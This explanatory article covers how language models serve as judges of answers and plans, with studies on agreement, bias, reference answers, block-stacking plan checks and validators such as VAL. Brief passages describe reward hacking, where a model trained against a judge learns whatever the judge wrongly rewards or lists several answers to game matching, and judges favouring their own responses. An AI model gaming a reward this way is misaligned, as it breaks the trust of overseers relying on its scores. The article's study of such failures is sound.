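# The reliability of language models as graders of plans

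## How language models came to grade other models' work

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. An LLM judge, also called "LLM-as-a-judge", is a language model prompted to grade the output of a model, often a different one. That output may be an answer, a summary, a piece of code or a plan. A plan is a proposed set of steps, usually ordered, that should reach a goal under stated constraints, such as a robot's moves, a travel itinerary, a series of calls to software tools or a research proposal. Researchers use judges to score benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and developers use them to train models. Grades of plans are harder to trust than grades of most other outputs, because a plan can have many correct forms, can be partly right, and may be impossible to check until someone carries it out. Judges were first widely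 used to grade chatbots, and much of the evidence about them still concerns chat.

### Why exact matching gave way

Older tests of language models mostly used questions with short, fixed answers. In a multiple-choice test, a program compares the model's letter with the correct one. In exact matching, it compares the model's text with a stored answer and counts any difference as an error. For translations and summaries, researchers used measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference text. These methods take little computation and give the same result every time, but they fail when good answers can look different, as when the task is to write a travel blog or explain inflation to a child. Ilia and Aziz (2026) compared automatic checks with human labels in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, and exact matching was among the worst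 even on factual questions.

Multiple-choice tests had a different problem, in that their scores could hide differences between models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of this kind, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Well before that, the scores had stopped reflecting differences that users noticed. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared LLaMA-13B, which had no training in following instructions, with Alpaca-13B, a version that did. Alpaca-13B scored only slightly higher on MMLU (48.1% against 47.0%) but much higher on open-ended questions that GPT-4 marked out of ten (4.53 against 2.61).

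Histories of language models as judges usually start with "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (Zheng et al., 2023). Others had already tried grading with a model, but this was the first systematic study of the practice. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, and both GPT-4 and 58 people (mostly graduate students) voted on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between two human voters.

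The 85% agreement figure excludes ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random voting would give 33%. Agreement rose with the gap between the two models being compared, from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. The votes recorded which answer people preferred, which may be the right measure for a chatbot, but people can prefer a plan that does not work.

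### Three ways to ask for a grade

Zheng and colleagues described three forms of judging, and most later judges are variations on them.

In single-answer grading, the prompt contains the user's question, one answer, and instructions for the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh certain qualities (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail), and give a short explanation followed by a score from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can read. In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two answers. The model must give a verdict of A, B or tie, and is warned not to let the answers' order, their length or the assistants' names affect it. Reference-guided grading adds a known answer to either prompt. The criteria then narrow to correctness and helpfulness, and the model must compare each answer with the known one and identify mistakes before giving a verdict.

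In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models under test. Scoring answers one at a time can miss small differences, and the scores may shift if the judge model changes. Giving the judge a reference answer helps a great deal, but one isn't always available. On ten mathematics questions, each tried in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference. The reference was GPT-4's own solution, produced in a separate request, so GPT-4 could often solve a problem and still accept a wrong solution to it.

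Blind judging, or grading without a reference, is the form of grading that matters most for plans, because a new task rarely comes with a known correct plan.

### From benchmarks into training

Language models quickly became common judges of generated text. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used a language model as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, compared with 43% that used human evaluation, and BLEU and ROUGE remained in use. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a judge against people, about a third of those that used one. Ilia and Aziz found much the same in the narrower field of research on how well models signal their own uncertainty. Of 67 papers, 38.8% used a judge to decide whether answers were correct, and 20.9% used exact or near-exact matching. Of the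 61 papers that used any automatic check, 14 had compared it with human judgement.

Even benchmarks with fixed answers now use language models as judges. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, each with a known answer. Scale AI, which runs a leaderboard for it, uses OpenAI's o3-mini to find the final answer in each response and compare it with the known one. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents (models that act step by step in software or a simulated world) remember what they have done. It uses free-form answers instead of multiple choice, and Qwen3-32B marks each one right or wrong. The researchers checked those marks against marks from four other models and from people.

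The move into training raises the stakes. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high scores become more likely. In mathematics and programming a program can often supply the score. Elsewhere, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) puts it, open-ended responses are too diverse for a simple match. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a judge grade each response against a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the task, and used the result as the score to train on. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual arithmetic. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid, and the judge answers yes or no to each. The reward is

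(weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights, ignoring signs).

A rubric for a plan might have weights of 5, 3 and −2. A plan that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault in the third earns (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. An empty page earns 0.2 because it also avoids the fault.

Gunjal and colleagues report gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, over training in which the judge gave a single overall rating. HealthBench itself relies on a model to apply criteria that physicians wrote, so models acted as judges in both the training and the evaluation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) puts several judges inside the training loop and uses the spread between their scores as part of the signal. A judge's mistake in a benchmark gives a wrong score, but in training it teaches the model to produce whatever the judge wrongly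 rewards.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge must accept or reject each of 100 plans, 10 of which are valid. A plan is valid if every step is possible when it is reached and the end state meets the goal. The table shows hypothetical verdicts from two judges. A false positive is an invalid plan that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a valid plan that it rejects.

| | How to compute it | Judge A | Judge B |
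|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans accepted | out of 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Invalid plans accepted | out of 90 | 1 | 8 |
| Agreement | correct verdicts ÷ all plans | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | valid plans accepted ÷ all plans accepted | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | valid plans accepted ÷ all valid plans | 10% | 80% |
| False positive rate | invalid plans accepted ÷ all invalid plans | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| False negative rate | valid plans rejected ÷ all valid plans | 90% | 20% |
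| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | 0.14 | 0.56 |

Both judges classify 90 of the 100 plans correctly, and half of the plans each one accepts are valid. But judge A rejects nine in ten of the valid plans. Its accuracy comes almost entirely from rejecting invalid plans, which make up 90 of the 100, so a judge that rejected every plan would also score 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It subtracts the agreement two graders would reach by chance, given how often each accepts plans, from their observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible gain over chance. Judge A accepts 2% of plans and 10% are valid, so chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.884. Observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.884) ÷ (1 − 0.884), or about 0.14. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Many papers instead report F1,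 the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.17 for judge A and 0.62 for judge B.

Agreement and precision also depend on the share of valid plans in the test set. If both judges grade a new set in which half the plans are valid, and their error rates stay the same, judge A's agreement drops to 54%, while judge B's is 86%. Readers therefore need to know the share of valid plans in a study's test set to interpret the agreement it reports.

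### Bias, repeatability and accuracy

Zheng and colleagues documented three kinds of error that have little to do with the content being judged. Judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Given two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict after their order was swapped in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%. Judges also favour longer answers. When the researchers padded a list by restating its items, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Judges may also favour their own work. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, though the paper had too little data to settle the point. Those models date from 2023, but the weakness persists in newer ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CodeJudgeBench*, found that every judge they tested on programming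 tasks was sensitive to the order of the responses, the names of variables and misleading comments in the code.

Swapping the order of the outputs and rerunning the judge measures how repeatable its verdicts are, but not how accurate. A judge that rejects every plan is perfectly repeatable, however good the plans are. When Zheng and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4's consistency under swapping rose from 65% to 77.5%, but they warned that this might not make it more accurate. Social scientists call these two properties reliability and validity, and Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) draw on that tradition in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* to question whether judges can serve as proxies for human judgement at all. Results for one judge also may not carry over to another. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that the early studies of strong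 models do not establish that smaller ones, run on a user's own machine, judge as well.

No fixed value of agreement or kappa can establish that a model judge is good enough, because people also disagree with each other, far more on some tasks than on others. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a pass-or-fail procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The procedure leaves out each person in turn and compares, item by item, how closely the judge and the omitted person match the remaining people's labels. A statistical test then determines whether the judge does at least as well as that person, within a margin that allows for the judge's lower cost (0.1 for crowd workers, 0.2 for experts). The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half the people. On expert votes from MT-Bench, none of six models passed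 with a plain prompt, including GPT-4o, which matched the majority vote on 68% of items.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the earlier test's requirement that the same people label every item. It replaces one human label per item with the judge's and tests whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Whether a judge passed depended most on the task. Both tests treat whatever the human labels agree on as correct, so a judge can pass by repeating mistakes that people share. For example, a judge could pass even if it and three human readers all miss that a plan uses a tool before fetching it.

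### Sources of truth for plans

Grades of plans can also be compared with other standards, and studies of plan judges have used five sources of truth. The same agreement figure can mean quite different things depending on which source was used.

A validator is a program that checks whether a plan is valid by running it through a formal model of the task. It accepts any correct plan, however unusual, but someone has to write the formal model first, and the verdict is only as reliable as that model's fit to the real task. A reference is a known correct plan. Comparing other plans with it is easy, but a good plan that takes a different approach can be marked wrong, which makes the ground-truth label itself a false negative.

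Human labels can cover tasks that nobody has formalised, but they cost more, people disagree, and a person who reads a plan may miss a step that would fail in practice. An expert rubric splits the verdict into separate criteria, so a plan that is partly right gets some credit. In HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria, but a model, GPT-4.1, decides whether a response meets them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) rechecked that grader against the physicians' own decisions on 3,000 sampled cases and found an average F1 of 0.71 across "met" and "not met". A rubric score from a model therefore reflects both the experts' choice of criteria and the model's errors in applying them.

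The last source is the outcome, measured after someone carries out the plan. It comes closest to what the user wanted, but it arrives late and depends on luck and execution as well as the quality of the plan. If people carry out only the plans that a judge accepted, they will find its false positives but not its false negatives.

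## Grading answers to questions against a known answer

A language model judges most reliably when a question has one right answer and the prompt contains it. The model then only has to decide whether two pieces of text give the same answer. Model judges agree with people about as much in this setting as they do in any other, so this level of agreement is a useful baseline for the results on plans.

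### One grading call

Zhao and colleagues publish the prompt they give their judge in AMA-Bench, the test of agents' memory. In one sample question, the model under test must identify which object is no longer visible after an agent in a simulated grid of rooms moves at step 1. The two-sentence reference answer names a purple box and adds that the box was visible at step 0, until the agent moved and its field of view changed. The model might reply only "The purple box".

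The judge's prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the model's reply. Its instructions are to consider whether the reply is factually correct compared with the reference, whether it is complete and relevant, and to respond with only yes or no. A program reports the share of yes verdicts as the model's accuracy.

Exact matching would reject this reply. A search for "purple box" would accept it, but would also accept "everything except the purple box". The judge has to recognise that the three words answer the question and that the rest of the reference is explanation. It can do that without the log of the agent's moves, which the model under test needed to find the answer.

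AMA-Bench uses Qwen3-32B as its judge. When Qwen3-32B had to answer the questions on real-world tasks from the logs, it got only 52% right, partly because the longer logs did not fit into its input. As a judge, it agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 300 answers written by GPT-5.2. It rejected 15 of the 205 answers that people marked correct and accepted 7 of the 95 that they marked wrong, which gives a kappa of about 0.83. Four other models graded the same answers with the same prompt and agreed with Qwen3-32B on between 84.7% (DeepSeek-v3.2) and 92.8% (GPT-5.4) of them.

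### Why comparing is easier than checking

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formally distinguish grading with a reference answer from grading without one. Let Q be the question, R the response and A the set of all correct answers to Q. Without a reference, the judge must decide whether R belongs to A, which for most questions means working out the answer. With a reference answer *a*, the judge must decide only whether R is equivalent to *a*, given Q, a task they call answer matching. For example, a program can tell that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number without knowing which equation they solve, and software that compares mathematical answers this way is very reliable.

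Matching responses against a reference answer gives the right verdict on every response only if the reference is correct and every other correct answer is equivalent to it. A judge that faithfully follows a wrong reference will accept responses that repeat its mistake and reject correct ones. Where correct answers differ in substance, the judge will reject all those that don't match the reference.

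### Tests against human labels

Trivia questions come close to meeting both conditions. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges* (not the 2026 paper of the same title), chose them so that any disagreement would come from the judge and not from the task. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection from quiz websites that lists several accepted short answers for each question. Eleven language models and two simple programs then graded every answer as correct or incorrect. One program required an exact match with a listed answer, and the other accepted any response that contained one.

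People found the grading easy. When three of them labelled the same 1,200 answers, each agreed with the majority vote 98.5% of the time on average. Scott's pi measures agreement beyond chance. It resembles Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from the two graders' combined rate of "correct" verdicts. On this measure, people scored 0.96 against their own majority. The best models, Llama-3 70B, Llama-3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, scored 0.87 or 0.88. Llama-3 8B scored only 0.59, even though its raw agreement was well above 80%.

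Even the best judges' estimates of accuracy differed from the human figure by up to 5 percentage points for some models. Ranking the models required much less accurate grading. The program that looked for a listed answer inside the response had a pi of only 0.64, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did (a rank correlation of 0.99), because its mistakes affected all of them in much the same way. A judge can therefore be accurate enough to pick the better of two models but too inaccurate to measure how often either one is right.

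When the researchers submitted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to every question, several judges, most notably Llama-2 70B, wrongly accepted many of them. The researchers suspect that when a reply is irrelevant, the judge mistakes the reference for the text it should grade. Some judges also rejected answers copied word for word from the reference list.

Chandak and colleagues compared matching with blind judging directly. Their first test used the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where a rule-based program can compare each final answer with the known one. They graded the responses of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways and measured each method against the program's verdicts:

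| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters), with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the same questions | 0.26 |

A very small model with the answer in front of it graded far better than a model about 400 times its size without it.

The second test used questions with answers in ordinary language, taken from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). The researchers removed the answer options, had four leading models respond freely, and graded 800 responses by hand. Recent models given the reference answer, including the small Qwen3-4B, agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Judges without the reference answer did clearly worse, and more than 80% of the errors by DeepSeek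 v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini were false positives.

The human graders could not have answered most of these questions either, so they too compared each response with the reference. The result therefore shows that models compare texts about as well as people do, but not that the references were right, since a mistake in one would mislead both people and models. The study also left out deliberate gaming, such as listing several answers in the hope that one will match. Training a model against such a judge could encourage this.

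### When the judge cannot answer the question itself

Answers to business and finance questions are harder to grade, because they are long and grading them takes expertise. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers. One question is how a two-year telephone lease affects the accounts for its first nine months. The tenant pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year, or $21,000 in total. Spread evenly, that is $10,500 a year, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. A tempting mistake is to report the $3,000 paid so far.

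The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Three people labelled each response, using the reference answer and instructions to mark the response wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 34B.

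The judges had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. Each judge graded responses with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge's grades and the human labels when the judge graded one response at a time.

| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
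|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
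| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on the questions it had got wrong, and most did little better than chance. The judges found it easier overall to choose between a right and a wrong response, but they again did worse on questions they had got wrong. With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.86 on questions it had got right and 0.16 on those it had got wrong.

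Part of the gap may have other causes. The questions that a model gets wrong are harder, and perhaps harder for anyone to grade. The share of correct responses probably also differs between the two groups, which affects kappa. That may be why GPT-4o, when given the expert's answer, had a higher kappa on the questions it had got wrong than on those it had got right. Comparisons along a single row don't have this problem, because only the reference changes while the judge and the responses stay the same. The expert's answer raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on the questions it had got wrong, and from 0.46 to 0.59 on those it had got right.

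The reference supplies knowledge that the judge lacks, so it helps less when the judge already has that knowledge. A reference that the judge writes for itself adds little or nothing when its answer is wrong, so the common advice to have a judge write out a solution before grading cannot be relied on for questions it gets wrong. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models that failed to answer a question still graded answers to it accurately once they had the reference.

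The same explanation accounts for some of judges' apparent favouritism towards their own responses. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models, especially when they had no reference answer or had written the reference themselves. A model that made a mistake while answering is likely to make it again while grading. Giving judges an expert's answer reduced the errors and narrowed the gap between how they graded their own responses and those of other models.

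These judges are now old, and current models would get more of the finance questions right, but the problem would remain on harder questions. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on whether statements were faithful to a source document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty statements a judge flags and the share of sound statements it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The worst judge scored 0.775 with the document, while the best scored 0.587 without it. Like a reference answer, a source document contains facts that a judge can't be expected to have.

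Judges that grade without a known answer also bunch their scores together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings changed between runs and clustered near the top of the scale. Most responses look good in isolation, and nothing in the prompt shows the judge what is missing.

### What a wrong reference does

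Krumdick and colleagues also tried references that were wrong on purpose. They edited the experts' answers so that the style stayed the same but the final answer changed. They then compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, combining the results of all five judges:

| Reference in the prompt | Cohen's kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 0.69 |
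| GPT-4o's answer, checked by people | 0.61 |
| Answer to some other question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's answer, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

Using the answer to a different question as the reference did no harm, presumably because the judges could identify it as irrelevant. The edited answers were plausible, and judges that followed them rejected correct responses. If the reference for the telephone lease gave $3,000, for example, a judge that followed it would mark the correct answer of $7,875 wrong. In some cases a judge detected the error in the reference and overruled it, but presumably it can do this only if it could already answer the question. More often, when a judge accepted a response that contradicted the wrong reference, it had misread one of the two and wrongly reported that they agreed.

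Faulty references also occur without anyone planting them. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's references for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong final answer or reasoning that did not support it. They corrected these references before using the questions. People need to check every reference, but they do not need to write them all. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as the experts' once someone had confirmed that they were right.

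### Partly correct answers

A grader giving a yes-or-no verdict must decide how incomplete an answer can be and still count as correct, and the reference answer alone doesn't determine this. Thakur and colleagues used a question about the five Tudor monarchs, excluding Lady Jane Grey, with the reference answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I". GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named a wrong person, such as James I, but only 34% of answers that were merely under-specified, such as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth". Many quizmasters would accept under-specified answers, but the human graders in the study counted them as wrong.

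Judges can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with people's on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, using official answers as the reference. The judge and people agreed in 88.3% of cases. In 10.8%, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, often because it was accurate but not specific enough, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. GPT-4o's accuracy would be 72% by people's verdicts and 62% by the judge's.

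Experts are not much more consistent. In the finance study, even with a reference and a strict rule, all three people gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the responses. In the labels released with *No Free Labels*, one person marked GPT-4o's answer on the difference between two kinds of pension plan correct, and two marked it "Not sure". Examiners disagreed more widely over a Thai bar exam essay in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it between 5.5 and 6. The models agreed with each other much more closely than the examiners did, but the examiners' marks are too far apart to establish whether the models' marks were right.

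One remedy is to grade item by item, as with a rubric. *VADE* (2026) did this for 60 answers in finance and law, using 632 items in total. The judge and a human reviewer agreed on 96.7% of the items. But an answer passed only if every item passed, so the 21 items they disagreed on led to different verdicts on 11 answers, and their agreement on whole answers was only 81.7%. Only one person reviewed each subject, so we don't know how often two human reviewers would have disagreed.

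*One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) compares a more recent judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. Three people and the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded 180 responses from assistants that serve a group of users, scoring each criterion separately. The judge agreed with the majority of the three people on 89.3% of the criteria, while pairs of people agreed on 89.8% on average. On whether a whole response passed, the judge agreed with the majority 88.9% of the time, and pairs of people agreed 86.3% of the time. For answers like these, a judge whose agreement with people is well below 100% may already agree with them about as often as they agree with one another.

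### Several acceptable answers

Many multiple-choice questions have more than one defensible answer without their options, because the options often show what sort of answer the examiner wants. Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that two people considered specific enough to have a single correct answer, which removed more than half of the original set. Their near-human agreement figures apply to the remaining questions, which leaned towards science and mathematics.

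They also give an example in which matching is the wrong method. The task is to draw a graph, meaning a set of points joined by lines, that contains a closed loop. If the reference is a triangle, a square is just as correct but does not match. Comparing a large graph with a reference can also take far more computation than looking for a loop, so checking the answer directly is easier here.

Summaries present the same difficulty, because two good summaries of a news article can select different facts, and a judge that compares them will find differences that are not errors. Kumar and colleagues gave judges a correct reference summary and asked them to find faults in other summaries of the same article. With only the reference, balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 reached with neither the reference nor the article. Adding the article to the prompt improved precision, but adding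 the reference as well cancelled 82% of that gain.

Chandak and colleagues suggest giving the judge a list of every distinct correct answer. TriviaQA already includes such lists, and they work well when the acceptable answers are a few versions of one name. A news article has too many acceptable summaries to list, so the researchers recommend grading summaries with rubrics. They suggest testing computer code by running it.

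## Why checking a plan differs from checking an answer

Checking a plan is more like checking computer code than checking the answer to a trivia question. The grader has to follow the plan step by step and keep track of what each step changes, rather than compare it with a known answer. A toy task with three blocks shows the difference.

### Three blocks and a robot arm

Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C stands on A. A robot arm that can hold one block at a time must rearrange them so that A is on B and B is on C. The arm's four actions are picking up a block from the table, putting a block down on the table, unstacking a block from another, and stacking a block on another.

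Each action in a plan has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) gives the formal definition of picking up a block. The block must be clear (nothing is on top of it), it must be on the table, and the arm must be empty. Afterwards, the arm holds the block, and those three facts are false.

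This six-action plan works:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | C on A; A and B on the table; arm empty |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Arm holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | A, B and C on the table; arm empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | Arm holds B; A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table; arm empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | Arm holds A; B on C; C on the table |
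| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on the table; arm empty |

A shorter plan sounds just as good: pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, stack it on B. It builds the tower from the bottom up and mentions both parts of the goal. It fails at the third action:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | C on A; A and B on the table; arm empty |
| 1 | Pick up B | Arm holds B; C on A; A on the table |
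| 2 | Stack B on C | B on C; C on A; A on the table; arm empty |
| 3 | Pick up A | Impossible, because C is on A |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Never reached |

"Pick up A" fails as step 3 but works as step 5 of the valid plan, because C has moved by then, so the error isn't in the wording. Whether a step is possible depends on the state when the arm reaches it, and the checker has to work out that state because the plan usually doesn't mention it.

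Checking that a plan meets its goals is not enough to show that the plan works. The failed plan puts B on C and then A on B, which is everything the goal requires. But a reader who accepts each step's effect without checking its preconditions ends up with A on B, B on C and C on A, a loop that real blocks can't form.

Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*, put the definition of a valid plan in formal terms. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at some moment. An action *a* has a set of preconditions pre(*a*), a set of facts it adds, add(*a*), and a set it deletes, del(*a*). The action is possible only if *s* contains everything in pre(*a*), and it then leads to the new state

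*s*′ = (*s* without del(*a*)) together with add(*a*).

Every action must pass this test in turn, and the final state must contain every fact in the goal. In the failed plan, pre(pick up A) includes "A is clear", but the state after step 2 does not.

### Why a reference plan is a poor guide

Under this definition, a plan's validity doesn't depend on its length or style. Here is another valid plan: unstack C from A, stack C on B, unstack C from B, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. Stacking C on B and removing it again is unnecessary, but the plan still works. This eight-action plan matches the six-action one only in the first position. The failed plan consists of the last four actions of the six-action plan in the same order. A measure that counts what share of a plan's actions also appear in the reference would give the failed plan 100% and the eight-action plan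 75%.

A benchmark can sometimes list every correct answer to a question that has several, but it can't list every valid plan. The arm could pick up B and put it down again any number of times before starting, so even a problem with three blocks has infinitely many valid plans. Outside toy tasks, valid plans may also have almost no words in common, as when one itinerary goes by train and another by air. For this reason, Huang and Zhang ran plans through a validator instead of comparing them with a stored "correct" plan, as some earlier studies had done.

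### How small errors add up

A judge comparing an answer with a reference makes one decision. A judge checking a plan makes at least one for every step, and a single mistake can reverse the verdict. Suppose a judge is right about 98% of steps and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it is right about every step is 0.98 to the power of the number of steps:

| Steps in the plan | Chance of no mistake |
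|---|---|
| 6 | 89% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |

To get through 20 steps without a mistake 95% of the time, the judge would have to be right about 99.7% of steps.

A judge of this kind would mostly make false negatives, rejecting a third of valid 20-step plans because one false alarm is enough to reject a plan. It would accept a 20-step plan with a single impossible step only about 1.4% of the time, because it would have to miss that step and raise no false alarm about the other 19. A judge that skims for overall plausibility would probably make the opposite error and accept invalid plans, since every sentence in the failed block plan is plausible. Two judges with the same accuracy per step can therefore make opposite kinds of errors, so researchers have to measure error rates on whole plans directly, as they have done for block-stacking.

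If a judge checked each step with 98% accuracy and its mistakes were independent, it would check about 67% of 20-step plans without a mistake. Real mistakes are not independent, and if they are concentrated in certain plans that confuse the judge throughout, it will check more than 67% of plans without a mistake at the same accuracy per step. On the other hand, a judge that gets the state wrong at step 4 carries the mistake into every later step that depends on it, and longer plans give it more to keep track of.

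### What a validator does

A validator avoids these errors by mechanically tracking how each action changes the state. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) built the best-known validator, VAL, for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. VAL takes a plan and a formal model of the task (the possible actions, the starting state and the goal), written in the field's standard language, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). Starting from the initial state, it checks each action's preconditions and applies its effects before moving to the next action. If it reaches the end of the plan, it checks whether the goal has been met.

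When a plan fails, VAL can report which precondition was unmet and what would have to change. For the failed block plan, its advice would be to make "A is clear" true before step 3, without specifying how. The repair that works is to move C to the table before doing anything else. The more obvious repair, inserting "unstack C from A" just before step 3, is impossible because B is on C by then. Howey and colleagues note that turning such advice into a repair is, in the worst case, as hard as planning from scratch.

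VAL also handles continuously changing quantities and actions that take time. Howey and colleagues used it on plans for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charge had to stay above a minimum while solar panels recharged it and instruments drained it. The charge may fall below the minimum partway through an activity, so checking it only at the start and end isn't enough. VAL has to solve equations for the whole interval, and it can do so only for certain kinds of equation.

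Validators also have faults. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found faulty plans that VAL accepted and correct ones that made it crash. They wrote a validator for part of PDDL and used proof-checking software to prove that it follows their definition of a valid plan. Such a proof rules out programming errors, but even a perfect validator would accept the failed plan if the formal model left out the rule that a block must be clear before the arm picks it up.

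### How hard checking is in theory

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work grows with its size. A problem is in P if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, which usually makes it manageable. Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. Classical planning covers tasks, like the blocks task, where the starting state is known and every action has a definite effect.

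| Question | Classical planning | Hierarchical planning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this plan valid? | In P | NP-complete |
| Is this valid plan as short as possible? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does any valid plan exist? | PSPACE-complete | No program can always decide |

Lin and colleagues confirm that one pass through a classical plan is enough to check whether it is valid. Finding a plan can be far harder. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a valid plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory and unlimited time. Even the shortest valid plan may be exponentially long relative to the task description. One pass over such a plan would take a very long time, so checking is quick only relative to the plan's length.

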